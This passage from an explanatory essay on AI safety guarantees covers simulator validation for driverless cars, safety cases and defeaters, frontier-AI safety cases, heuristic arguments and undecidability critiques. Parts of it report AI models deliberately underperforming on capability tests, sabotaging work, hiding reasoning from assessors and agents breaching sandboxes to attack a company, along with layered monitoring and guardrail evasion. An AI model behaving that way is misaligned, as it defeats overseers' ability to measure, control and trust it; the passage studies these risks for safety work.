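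So the simulator was good at finding tests worth running. Only 2 per cent of the cases were unsafe, so a random choice would seldom have included one. But the track results are weak evidence of safety. Five clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45 per cent, and the seven cases do not give an estimate of t because they were not a random sample.

Individual runs also differed a great deal. In one case the smallest distance was 5.85 metres in the simulator and 1.94 metres in the first run on the track. Some of the difference arose because a person had to start the dummy by hand. Fremont and colleagues therefore put the dummy's actual movements from four track runs into the simulator and simulated each run five times. At the worst moment, the simulated and real paths of the car still differed by 5 to 11 on a scale that combines metres and seconds. Even identical simulations differed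 from each other by 1 to 4, because Apollo did not always respond the same way.

If real paths always stayed within a known distance of the simulated ones, a large enough safety margin in the simulator would guarantee safety on the track. But the roads at the site are only about 6 metres wide, so a margin that covered the gap between real and simulated paths would leave the car no room to drive. Fremont and colleagues concluded that their simulator was not accurate enough to derive guarantees about the real car from simulation alone.

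### Simulators learned from recordings

Engineers had to collect hundreds of gigabytes of laser scans and tens of thousands of photographs to build the digital copy of the test site. Newer simulators are neural networks trained on driving recordings to generate what a car's sensors would pick up next. GAIA-2, which the British company Wayve presented in 2025, generates matching video for several cameras and responds to the car's movements, so a driving system can steer through scenes that nobody filmed. In February 2026, Waymo announced a similar simulator that is based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 and also generates laser-scanner data.

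These simulators could narrow the gap in ordinary scenes, because they learn from data how real streets look and how real drivers behave. They also make unusual situations easy to create. But recordings contain few of the events that matter most for safety, so the network has to extrapolate where its errors would do the most harm. For instance, it may generate a convincing video of a car skidding on ice in which the car stops too soon.

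Realistic video is therefore not enough to support a failure rate. A more relevant test would run the same driving software in generated and real versions of the same situations, as Fremont and colleagues did at GoMentum, and compare how often it fails in each. If 300 randomly chosen pairs showed no disagreement about whether the software failed, we could say with 95 per cent confidence that the two versions disagree in at most 1 per cent of such situations. That would help find faults in a car that fails once in 50 trips, but it would add almost no support to a claim of one failure in a million.

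## Safety cases: structured arguments that combine proofs with other evidence

In a *safety case*, the people responsible for a system set out their evidence and explain step by step why it shows that the system is safe enough for one particular use and setting. A regulator deciding whether to allow a car with a vision network to drive through a town, for example, might have a theorem about its braking, a record of simulated trips and the operator's promise to maintain the brakes. The theorem assumes correct measurements, the simulated trips may leave out fog, and the operator may break the promise. Safety engineers doubt that any single proof will ever cover such a system, so they write a safety case to explain how the evidence is supposed to fit together.

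The UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and carmakers, hospitals and others later adopted them (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). A proof can be part of the evidence in a safety case.

### A safety case for the braking car

A safety case consists of claims, evidence, and arguments that connect them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) defines an argument as a rule that leads from what people know or assume to the claim. A *defeater* is a reason the argument might fail.

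For the car, the top claim might be that on dry roads in daylight, at up to 20 m/s, it hits a stationary obstacle in at most 1 of 1,000 encounters. Three smaller claims support it:

| Status | Claim | Support | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved | The car stops in time if its sensors report the obstacle from 30 metres away, with errors of at most 0.5 metres and 0.5 m/s, and its brakes deliver at least 8 m/s² | Machine-checked proof | The code in the car differs from the program in the proof |
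| Simulated | The sensors do this in at least 999 of 1,000 encounters | 3,000 independent simulated encounters without a failure | The simulator never shows a low sun |
| Assumed | The brakes deliver at least 8 m/s² on dry roads | None, as the operator is responsible for maintenance | Worn tyres |

If all three claims are true, the car can hit an obstacle only when the sensors fail, which happens in at most 1 of 1,000 encounters.

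*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of defeater. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false. If a test car with worn tyres slows at only 6.5 m/s², it needs 30.8 metres instead of 25 to stop from 20 m/s, so the assumption about the brakes is wrong. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt the support for a claim that may still be true. The sensors might work in a low sun, but 3,000 simulated encounters without a low sun are no evidence that they do.

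Engineers can answer a defeater with new evidence, such as track tests at sunset, or change the system by adding a sensor for tyre wear. They can also narrow the top claim to exclude the first and last hours of daylight. If they do none of these, the doubt stays in the document, where the regulator can see it and decide whether to accept it.

### Deductive and inductive steps

The step from the three claims to the top claim is *deductive*, because the conclusion must be true if the premises are. The step from simulated encounters to real ones is *inductive*. The trials make the claim about the sensors more likely, but it could be false even if every trial was run and recorded correctly.

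In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby recommend making the argument deductive wherever possible. For example, an engineer who writes "the sensors never failed in simulation, so they will rarely fail on the road" would have to add a premise, perhaps that failures are no more common on the road than in the simulator. This moves the doubt from the reasoning into a written premise that others can challenge, and only evidence about simulators and roads can reduce that doubt.

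### How doubt adds up

Suppose a case has five premises, each 95 per cent likely to be true, and the top claim follows if all five are true. If the premises are independent, the probability that all are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent. In practice they may not be independent, because one mistaken belief about the roads might have spoiled both the simulator and the brake tests. In the worst case, the five 5 per cent risks never overlap, so they add up to 25 per cent and the probability that all the premises are true falls to 75 per cent. With 20 such premises, the probability would be about 36 per cent if they were independent, but could be as low as zero if they were not.

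These figures are lower limits for the top claim, because the car may be safe even if a premise is false. To guarantee 99 per cent confidence in that claim without assuming that the premises are independent, the argument needs 99.8 per cent confidence in each of its five premises.

Independence matters much more for backups. Suppose a developer runs an AI agent in a sandbox and also has a monitor watch it. Either safeguard can stop a dangerous action, and each fails in 10 per cent of cases. Both fail in 1 per cent of cases if their failures are independent, but in 10 per cent if they fail in the same cases, and then the second safeguard adds nothing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes four layers of protection, meant to reduce dependence on any one of them. The company tightened its safeguards after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, which it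 took as a warning against relying on sandboxing alone. Its safety case therefore also needs evidence that an agent clever enough to get through one layer would not get through the others.

The 95 per cent in such calculations is usually a guess. One alternative is to count defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong. According to *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), Goodenough and colleagues proposed writing 4|5 if engineers have resolved four of five defeaters. But the unresolved one might be fatal to the argument, and adding and resolving ten trivial defeaters would turn 4|5 into 14|15 without making the system safer. Bloomfield and Rushby think that no single number can express confidence in a case. They ask for separate accounts of the positive argument, the defeaters and the remaining doubts.

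### Checking the argument by machine

A computer can check the deductive steps in a safety case. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) does this for cases in the style of Bloomfield and Rushby, using a reasoning program called s(CASP). The program works backward from the top claim to its support and can handle rules with exceptions, such as "this claim holds unless someone establishes a defeater".

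Suppose the top claim for the car covered driving at night, but the simulated encounters all took place in daylight. A search for supporting evidence would find none for night driving. The program could also find a contradiction if one page required braking at 8 m/s² and another allowed tyres that can deliver only 6.5 m/s². However, it could not detect that the simulator lacks a low sun unless someone had written down that low sun matters.

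A machine could find some of the mistakes in real safety arguments. Feakins and colleagues identify a published argument about frontier AI in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough. They found the omission by reading, but a simple check of the diagram's structure would also find it.

Evidence that formal checking catches important errors in practice is thin. In 2015, Patrick Graydon of NASA reviewed proposals for formal safety arguments and found little evidence that the benefit is worth the cost. Formal notation also excludes readers who do not know logic, some of whom may have relevant practical knowledge, such as a mechanic's knowledge of tyres.

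### Safety cases for frontier models

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that companies building the most capable models should be able to explain why they think a model is safe enough to develop or deploy. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) began to sketch what such explanations might look like for future models. For the most severe risks from the models of the time, it considered it sufficient to argue that a model will not do the harmful thing because tests show that it cannot, which is called an *inability argument*.

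The inability argument stops working once a model might be capable of the harm. In 2024 Anthropic published safety case sketches for an imagined model whose developers cannot rule out that it could cause a catastrophe, or that it could deliberately do badly on tests of its abilities. The second possibility undercuts every inability argument, because a poor test result no longer shows that the model lacks the ability.

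*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) relies on incentives instead. It concerns a system trained by having AI debaters argue over answers, and a developer would have to defend four claims:

- Training has come close to a state in which no debater can gain by changing its strategy.
- In such a state, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
- The error rate stays below a stated limit during use, while training continues.
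- Errors at that rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The second claim is mathematical, but it also depends on people usually rewarding correct answers. The fourth limits where the argument can be used, because a low error rate does not rule out disaster when a single wrong answer could cause one.

Anthropic went beyond sketches in 2025 and published a report on the risk that a deployed model, Claude Opus 4, might sabotage people's work. In a talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Anthropic's Sam Bowman explains that his team tried to group its claims loosely but ended up defending a few dozen small claims instead of three big ones. The team then wrote a couple of pages for each of nine ways the model could do harm, explaining why the evidence made the risk low. This structure is much looser than the car's. No theorem connects the claims, and the argument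 does not cover any other way the model could do harm.

Feakins and colleagues argue that most work on AI safety cases starts too late. Developers build a model, test it and then claim that it is safe to release because they found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and testing it against bird strikes is only one step near the end. A safety case should therefore begin with the design and continue until the system is retired.

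In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The documentation covers how the model is trained to behave, how it is confined and how it is monitored. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and admits they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because unexpected behaviour emerges at each new level of capability. According to Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, the training run pauses automatically if nobody answers a priority alert within a set time.

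These guidelines cover only training, not a model's use inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release. It had also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after poor results on tests of honesty and of staying within its instructions. Negative evidence can therefore stop a release at OpenAI, though the tests alone might have been enough without a safety case.

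### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson of MIT has long objected to safety cases because people who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She prefers analyses that start with how a system could cause harm.

A safety case can simply confirm what its writers already believed, a problem engineers call *paper safety*. The standard example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. Completed in 2005, it missed the danger of fuel reaching a hot pipe. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for some 30 years. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt has similarly argued that safety cases for frontier AI harm people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting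 evidence.

Defenders reply that someone must have the job of attacking the case. Bloomfield and Rushby ask for a systematic search for defeaters and for counter-cases, which argue that the system is *unsafe*. Under OpenAI's guidelines, someone from another team looks for holes in the argument, estimates the risk separately and writes a dissent, and the training team has to respond. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist can each veto the training run.

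All of these people work for OpenAI, so outside challenge matters too. In November 2026 the company signed agreements with four independent assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether training rewarded subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether models have attempted it in internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. If a model can hide its reasoning, finding no attempts in tests or internal use is weak evidence that there were none.

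Apollo may publish unfavourable findings, although OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but objects that the assessors do not get the employee-level access that OpenAI's Sam Altman had promised. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, he also worries about safety arguments that work through a list of risks, and doubts that the full guidelines would be enough for a sufficiently advanced AI. Independent critics may think of risks that the developers left off such a list, but they can't show that it is complete.

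A newer worry is that AI can now write the safety case. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a document may look coherent even if nobody understands it. The paper proposes that the person who approves a system should show that they can explain the argument, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. That person would also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters.

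Barrett and colleagues started from a safety case by Google DeepMind in a trial with a fictional robot manufacturer that wants an AI agent to write its code. They withdrew one of its justifications for the oversight of the agent's code and raised new questions about timing. For instance, shutting down a bad agent does not remove its code from robots that customers have already bought. The exercise was useful to them, but they have not yet tested the method on real decision-makers.

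### Heuristic arguments

In a safety case, people judge how far a new defeater should lower their confidence. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), who worked at the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), look for a mathematical rule that could similarly adjust confidence in statements about numbers, programs and, eventually, neural networks.

When nobody knows of a connection between two quantities, mathematicians often treat them as independent and estimate the expected value of their product by multiplying their expected values. If someone then points out a connection, they revise the estimate. A *heuristic argument* starts from this habit. It proves nothing, but it does not require running the program on samples either.

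Suppose we add a third unit, ReLU(x₁), to the small network from the discussion of neural network verification, which has units ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The inputs are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and the network fails when all three units are on. Each unit is on half the time, so a first estimate of the failure rate is ½ × ½ × ½, or 1/8.

Then someone notices that x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ add to 2x₁, so if both are positive, x₁ must be too. The third unit is therefore on whenever the first two are, and the estimate rises to ½ × ½ = 1/4. This happens to be exactly right, because the first two units are both on when x₁ > |x₂|, which is true for a quarter of all inputs. From the three separate probabilities alone, one could prove only that the failure rate is between 0 and 1/2.

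Estimating a failure rate by assuming that units are independent is most attractive for rare failures. Suppose a failure requires 30 units to be on at once, and each is on half the time. If the units were independent, the failure rate would be about one in a billion, far too low to measure with a million trials. But if an unnoticed connection made all 30 switch on together, the true rate would be one half.

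Twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13) show how well the method can work and how someone could abuse it. If the primality of n and of n + 2 were independent, there should be about 6,250 pairs below a million. But if n is odd, n + 2 is odd as well, which doubles the estimate to about 12,500. Accounting for divisibility by 3 lowers it to about 9,400, and doing the same for all larger primes gives 8,248, close to the true number of 8,169. Someone who wanted a high estimate could have stopped at 12,500 and still mentioned only real connections.

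Christiano and colleagues want a *heuristic estimator*, an algorithm that takes a quantity and a list of arguments about it and returns an estimate. Their main open problem is to find one that allows good uses of the presumption of independence without letting spurious arguments distort its estimates. They describe a simple candidate and show that it is inadequate.

In 2025 Neyman proposed a related conjecture about certain random circuits that turn one string of bits into another of the same length. With 30 bits, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and by chance roughly 1,000 of these should give outputs that also end in ten zeros. If a circuit has no such input, that is almost certainly not a coincidence. Neyman conjectured that, for circuits of every size, there is always a short explanation in such cases that a computer can quickly check. Nobody has proved this. If it is false, some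 networks may behave safely for reasons that have no short explanation.

Results on trained networks are modest. In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of ARC tried to estimate how often language models with one, two or four layers produce a particular rare output. One of their methods splits the model's internal activity into two parts, treats them as independent, and combines every first part with every second part, so a thousand samples yield a million combinations. This method did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling.

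ARC has since aimed for estimates at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation, using an explanation of how the network works. The compact proofs of Gross and colleagues need similar explanations but, unlike heuristic arguments, must also allow for the worst case in whatever remains unexplained. Finding these explanations is still the hard part. In 2026 ARC published a collection of trained networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters each as a challenge to other researchers, including some with only a few hundred parameters that ARC could not fully explain.

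## Do undecidability and complexity results rule guarantees out?

Someone may yet explain the small networks that ARC could not, but other obstacles are permanent. Logicians proved in the 1930s that no method can answer certain questions for all programs, and since 2025 several papers have used such results to argue that guarantees for advanced AI are impossible. Everyone accepts the theorems, but there is disagreement about what they imply for systems that people design.

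### What Rice and Gödel proved

Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose such a decider, H, existed. One could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code, loops forever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs forever". H is wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist.

In 1953 Henry Rice extended this to nearly every question about what programs do. *Rice's theorem* concerns properties of a program's behaviour, not its text. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether that program has it.

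*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives a proof that suits programs written by an AI. Suppose a checker could always decide whether a program ever deletes a certain database. For any program M and input w, we could write a new program that first runs M on w with no visible effect and then deletes the database. The new program deletes it only if M stops on w. The checker's answer would therefore reveal whether M stops, which no program can work out in every case. For other properties, one replaces the deletion with another behaviour that changes the answer.

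Gödel's *incompleteness theorem*, from 1931, applies to any set of axioms that covers basic arithmetic, contains no contradiction and is simple enough for a computer to list. Some true statements about whole numbers have no proof from those axioms. This follows from Turing's result. If the axioms proved every true statement of the form "M never stops on w" and no false ones, a computer could run M on w while also listing all the proofs. Eventually either M would stop or a proof that it never stops would appear, so the computer could decide every case, which Turing showed is impossible.

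Rice's theorem rules out a single method that decides a nontrivial property of behavior for every program, and Gödel's theorem rules out a single set of axioms that proves every truth of arithmetic. Neither rules out a proof about one particular program. For example, a few lines are enough to prove that Hoare's division program stops whenever the divisor is greater than zero.

For a ban such as "never delete the database", undecidability also limits checkers in only one direction. A checker can detect every program that breaks the ban by running the program until it deletes the database. But no sound checker can approve every program that complies with the ban, because a program that has run harmlessly for any number of steps might still delete the database on the next one.

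### Programs that contradict their checker

The trick in Turing's proof, a program that consults its checker and does the opposite, is also the basis of Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*. They conclude that a safe and trusted AI system cannot be an artificial general intelligence (AGI). Their definitions are strict:

- A system is *safe* if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know".
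- It is *trusted* if people assume that it is safe.
- It is an *AGI* if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

Suppose a system A judges whether programs stop, and always gives some answer. A program G runs A on G's own code, loops forever if A answers "stops", and otherwise stops at once. The answer "stops" would therefore be false, so a safe A never gives it, and G stops. Anyone who accepts that A is safe can follow this proof, but A can never state its conclusion. Retraining A to handle G would not help, because someone could write another program that contradicts the new version.

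Relaxing the definition of safety does not remove the problem either. Panigrahy and Sharan also consider systems whose probability of answering "halts" only has to be within 0.25 of the program's true probability of halting. Such a system must still always abstain on some program that provably halts with a probability of at least 99 per cent.

The argument is valid, but its main conclusion depends on a definition of AGI that a system fails if it misses a single problem. People also fail this definition. Suppose a program asks Alice whether it will stop, runs forever if she says yes, and stops if she gives any other answer. If Alice never makes a false claim, she can't say yes, so her colleagues can prove that the program stops but she can't say so. She therefore fails the definition, yet few people would conclude that she lacks general intelligence.

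A designer can avoid this limit by not requiring one system to solve everything. A second system that assumes A is safe can certify G, though there will be a different program that it cannot certify. Panigrahy and Sharan say that a safe, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems, and that looser definitions may be good enough in practice.

Pérez-Acle shows that any sound set of rules for certifying safe programs fails to certify some safe program about as long as the rules themselves. This program searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs a forbidden operation if it finds one. Since the rules are sound, the search never succeeds and the program never performs the operation. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple certifiers, and each was about a thousand characters longer than its certifier. But the uncertified program does nothing except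 search forever, so a user loses very little by not being able to run it.

To see how often ordinary programs are hard to check, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random ones, of which about 1.6 per cent were unsafe. Among the longest programs, running each for eight steps missed 30 per cent of the unsafe ones, while running each for 128 steps missed none. This suggests that hard cases are rare unless someone constructs them. However, the figures leave out programs whose behaviour the reference methods could not settle, and those are the most likely to be hard. The result also may not apply to an AI trying to get past a checker, because it would not write programs at random.

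### Arguments from complexity of description

Two other papers start from *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because a short loop can print it. A list of a million coin toss results almost always has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the list can reproduce it.

In 1974 Gregory Chaitin proved a version of Gödel's theorem about this quantity. For any sound proof system, there is a number n such that the system cannot prove that any particular string has complexity greater than n. Suppose a system could prove this about some string for n = 1 billion. A program could then search through all proofs until it found one of these, and print the string. The program would need about 30 bits to store n, plus a fixed part that might take 100,000 bits. So a program of about 100,030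 bits would print a string that provably needs more than a billion, which is impossible if the system is sound.

Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) applies this to chatbots in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025). *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the paper in May 2026. NIST presented the result as a proof that no finite set of guardrails is robust against all adversarial prompts, which are designed to make a system break its rules.

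The theorem does not support this. Vassilev considers a forbidden prompt x and the statement "every algorithm that outputs x is longer than n". By Chaitin's argument, the checker behind the guardrails cannot prove this statement for large n, even when it is true. But a guardrail only has to detect that a prompt is forbidden, which doesn't require determining how complex the prompt is.

Suppose the policy forbids every prompt that contains the word "bomb". There are infinitely many such prompts, and some have enormous complexity, so the theorem applies to them. Yet a one-line filter catches them all. The search procedure in Vassilev's proof also goes through all forbidden prompts up to a given length. To do that, a program must be able to tell which prompts are forbidden, so it could serve as a perfect filter.

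A second theorem is meant to cover real systems, which accept prompts of limited length. In one of its two cases, the statement about x is false for every forbidden prompt. Vassilev counts the checker's failure to prove this false statement as confirming the theorem, but confirming it would require a *true* statement that the checker cannot prove.

NIST's conclusion may well be right, but for a reason that concerns language and does not depend on Gödel's theorem. Vassilev points out that a request about how people break banks' encryption could come from a historian, an academic or a thief, and that attackers can disguise requests as poems or role-play. A filter that has to judge intent from such text will probably make mistakes.

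Designers can avoid the assumption of free-text prompts by having users choose from a fixed menu, or by limiting what the system can do after an attack succeeds. NIST recommends constantly searching for new attacks, updating frequently, and preparing to limit damage and recover quickly, which is good advice whether or not the proof is valid.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) builds on Vassilev's paper and applies the idea to single decisions. A string x records an AI's input, its output and the policy it should obey. Hasan proves that for large n, no sound verifier can prove both that x complies with the policy and that x has complexity greater than n. This is correct, because no sound verifier can prove the complexity claim for large n. But Hasan then concludes that no verifier can certify all compliant cases of high complexity. That doesn't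 follow, because certifying a case requires proving only that x complies.

For example, x might contain a gigabyte of camera noise and a chosen speed of 15 m/s, under a policy that limits the speed to 20 m/s. The noise gives x enormous complexity, but the verifier only needs to compare two numbers. If a computer can check a policy case by case, as it can here, a verifier can certify every compliant case.

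Hasan sensibly recommends that AI systems attach a proof to each output, much as in proof-carrying code. But a fixed checker has to accept those proofs, so if Hasan's conclusion were true for all policies, it would limit this design too.

### The cost of an answer

Undecidability requires programs with unlimited time or memory. A real computer has finitely many states, so one can in principle run a program until it stops or a state repeats, and then its whole future is known. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that undecidability applies even to finite systems because of Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which shows that no algorithm can decide, for every logical formula, whether some finite structure satisfies it. But the theorem allows structures of any finite size. The size of a particular computer is fixed, so the question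 is decidable for that computer, and the difficulty is the amount of computation needed to answer it.

Checking every state can take far too long. A program that uses only 100 bits of memory can have 2¹⁰⁰ states, and going through a billion of them per second would take about 40 trillion years. A time limit helps, since a checker can run the program until the limit. Pérez-Acle proves that no always-correct checker can do much better on every program, because one can again write a program that runs the checker on itself and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. In the worst case, reading the code in advance therefore saves little time compared with running it in a sandbox that blocks the forbidden operation.

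Robin Young of the University of Cambridge asks how expensive it is for an AI to check its understanding of its rules. *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification* (2025) gives the example of an AI told to be helpful, be honest and protect privacy. Each term has two possible meanings:

| Term | First meaning | Second meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Provide what users request | Serve users' best interests |
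| Honest | State no falsehoods | Actively correct misconceptions |
| Privacy | Share no data externally | Record no conversations |

Five of the eight combinations satisfy both constraints. An AI that provides whatever users request needs the conversation history, so it must record conversations. An AI that corrects misconceptions must serve users' best interests, because a correction may go against what they asked for.

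If a question contains n ambiguous terms with two possible meanings each, there are 2ⁿ combinations of meanings. Young proves that deciding whether any combination satisfies all the constraints is NP-complete, by turning each variable of a 3-SAT problem into an ambiguous term and each clause into a constraint. Young infers that an AI that answers such complex questions quickly cannot be verifying its interpretation completely.

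This holds only for the hardest cases, and only if NP-complete problems have no fast general method. Verifying ReLU networks is also NP-complete, yet current tools often succeed at it. With 20 ambiguous terms there are about a million combinations, which a computer can check in seconds. Developers could also choose the meanings themselves before release. Young's proof shows that checking a given interpretation against the constraints is quick. A consistent interpretation can still give the terms the wrong meanings, and faster computers would not fix that.

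Young's second argument is about harm. In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (2025), O stands for whether something is really harmful and I for the AI's specification of harm. The entropy H(O) measures the uncertainty about O, and the mutual information I(O; I) measures how much of this uncertainty the specification removes. Young claims that for any ambiguous concept that depends on the outside world,

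I(O; I) < H(O)

so that no specification of harm is ever complete.

Young derives this partly from the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing data cannot add information about their source. But the theorem establishes only "less than or equal to". If half of all cases are harmful, H(O) is 1 bit, and a specification that classified every case correctly would also provide 1 bit. Getting "less than" requires assuming that the specification always leaves some doubt about what is harmful. This assumption is plausible, since doctors still disagree about harm after centuries of practice, but it is the point in dispute.

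*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a specification of harm can be safe even if every such specification is incomplete. A factory robot that stops whenever anyone enters its cage protects people, although its rule is a very poor definition of harm because most visits would have been harmless. Young's own proposal is similar. Hardware would limit a robot's speed, force and reach whatever its software does, just as a circuit breaker cuts the current regardless of what anyone intended.

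A formal definition of harm can also take a lot of computation to apply. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, as a starting point, that an event causes harm if its outcome is worse than a stated default and an alternative would have led to a better outcome. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) shows that, under a definition of this kind, deciding whether an action harmed someone probably takes time exponential in the number of variables. The paper nevertheless predicts that this will not be a major obstacle in practice.

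### AI systems that change themselves

A proof about one program may not cover its next version. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment* extends its argument to systems that modify themselves and to supervisors that check other supervisors. As with Rice's theorem, though, a designer can still require a proof for each modification and reject any that lacks one, even though no method can judge every possible modification.

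*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) analyses what such updates can change. In Lu's model, an agent proposes solutions, a sound checker accepts or rejects them, and permissions limit what the agent may do. Lu calls the set of tasks for which the checker could accept a permitted solution the *closure frontier*. If an update widens neither what the checker accepts nor what the permissions allow, the new agent may find solutions faster, but it cannot solve any task outside the old frontier.

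Lu demonstrates this with small programs made of logic gates. In the simplest, two lower gates each take two of the four inputs and pass their results to a top gate. All three start as AND gates, and the agent may change only the lower ones, to OR or XOR. It must make the program output 1 if the first two inputs are both 1 or the last two are both 1. For the inputs 1, 1, 0, 0, the output should be 1. But the second lower gate receives two zeros and outputs 0 whichever type it is, so the top AND gate also outputs 0. Even a better search therefore cannot find a correct program unless the agent is allowed to change the top gate.

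Lu compared blind search with a search that learns from the checker's counterexamples, using programs with eight inputs in which any gate could be changed. Feedback reduced the average number of calls to the checker from 1,094 to about 10, but both searches could solve the same 2,187 tasks. These agents were simple search procedures without neural networks, and Lu does not claim any limit on how fast real AI can improve.

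The theorem is elementary, as Lu says, but it supports the paper's headline claim. It is also encouraging for people who want guarantees, because every accepted solution is correct however the agent rewrites its search, as long as the checker is sound and the agent cannot alter it. Designers who want the agent to do more can widen its permissions or replace the checker, but either change needs a new proof.

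### Refusing what nobody can prove safe

People who favour proofs have a general reply to the impossibility results, which is to design systems to be verifiable, reject all others, and accept the loss of capability. Tegmark and Omohundro accepted that loss when they proposed chips that run only programs with a proof. Even *The Alignment Trap* (2025), which claims that no system can be both AI and safety-critical, includes limiting capability until verification is feasible among its options. Its claim rests on defining AI as technology for situations that nobody can enumerate. But a proof can cover situations without enumerating them, as the braking theorem does for infinitely many speeds and distances.

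Pérez-Acle states the condition for this reply to work. Let P be the set of safe programs and O the programs that a gatekeeper is obliged to admit. The gatekeeper needs a set A such that

O ⊆ A ⊆ P

and a computer must be able to decide whether a program is in A. A includes everything the users need and nothing unsafe, but it can leave out any number of other safe programs. For example, the verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to an operating-system kernel, rejects every program that it cannot prove safe.

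How much is lost depends on the verifier. Pérez-Acle tested a crude rule that admits a system only if it contains no forbidden operation. It admitted 72 per cent of the safe systems with three states but only 47 per cent of those with five. Better methods, tested on all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions in a small language, determined whether the program was safe in 98.2 per cent of cases, with no errors.

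In one of Pérez-Acle's examples, the gatekeeper has to refuse a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upward and performs a forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. Mathematicians have found none below 4 × 10¹⁸, but nobody has proved the conjecture, so nobody can certify the program.

A mathematician who wants to run this search can rewrite the program to print the number instead. The program then contains no forbidden operation, so a verifier can approve it by reading its text. If the rules also require every program to finish, the mathematician has to set an upper limit on the search, perhaps a trillion. This limit excludes only an endless search, which no real computer could complete.

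The loss is much larger when nobody knows how to rewrite the system. People use language models to handle requests that no programmer foresaw, and a gatekeeper that required proof that each answer was good advice would have to reject nearly all of them. None of these theorems determines whether engineers can build an equally useful system that is easier to verify.

The theorems show that a gatekeeper for all possible programs must sometimes refuse a safe one, admit an unsafe one or fail to answer. Designers can choose among these failures and try to make them rare, but they can't eliminate all three. For a particular trained network, the theorems don't determine whether a useful proof exists or is short enough to find. Rice's theorem doesn't explain why the ACAS Xu networks are now easy to verify and large language models are not, since both are fixed programs on finite machines.

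## Can a specification say what people mean?

A verifier can only prove the requirement that somebody has written down. Suppose a programmer wants to sort a list of numbers and writes a single postcondition, that the output list is in order:

out[i] ≤ out[j] whenever i < j

If a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order. The programmer forgot to require that each value occur as often in the output as in the input. Requiring only that the output contain every value from the input would allow the output 1, 3 for the input 3, 1, 3, which loses one of the threes.

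The two requirements allow only one correct output when a program sorts numbers, but they may allow several when it sorts a hospital's patients by surname, because two patients called Smith can come in either order. A receptionist who had already sorted the list by appointment time may expect the Smith with the earlier appointment to come first, but a program that satisfies both requirements can put that patient second.

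### Errors that survived proof

A sorting program that returns an empty list is obviously wrong, because everyone knows what sorting means. Gaps in the specification of security software are harder to notice. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes AI coding agents writing such software in SPARK, a part of the programming language Ada that tools can analyse formally. The agents read the published standards and wrote the specifications, the code and the tests. A verifier, GNATprove, reported every obligation it could not prove, and the agents kept revising until none was left. A human supervisor gave general directions and reviewed the results but wrote no code or proofs.

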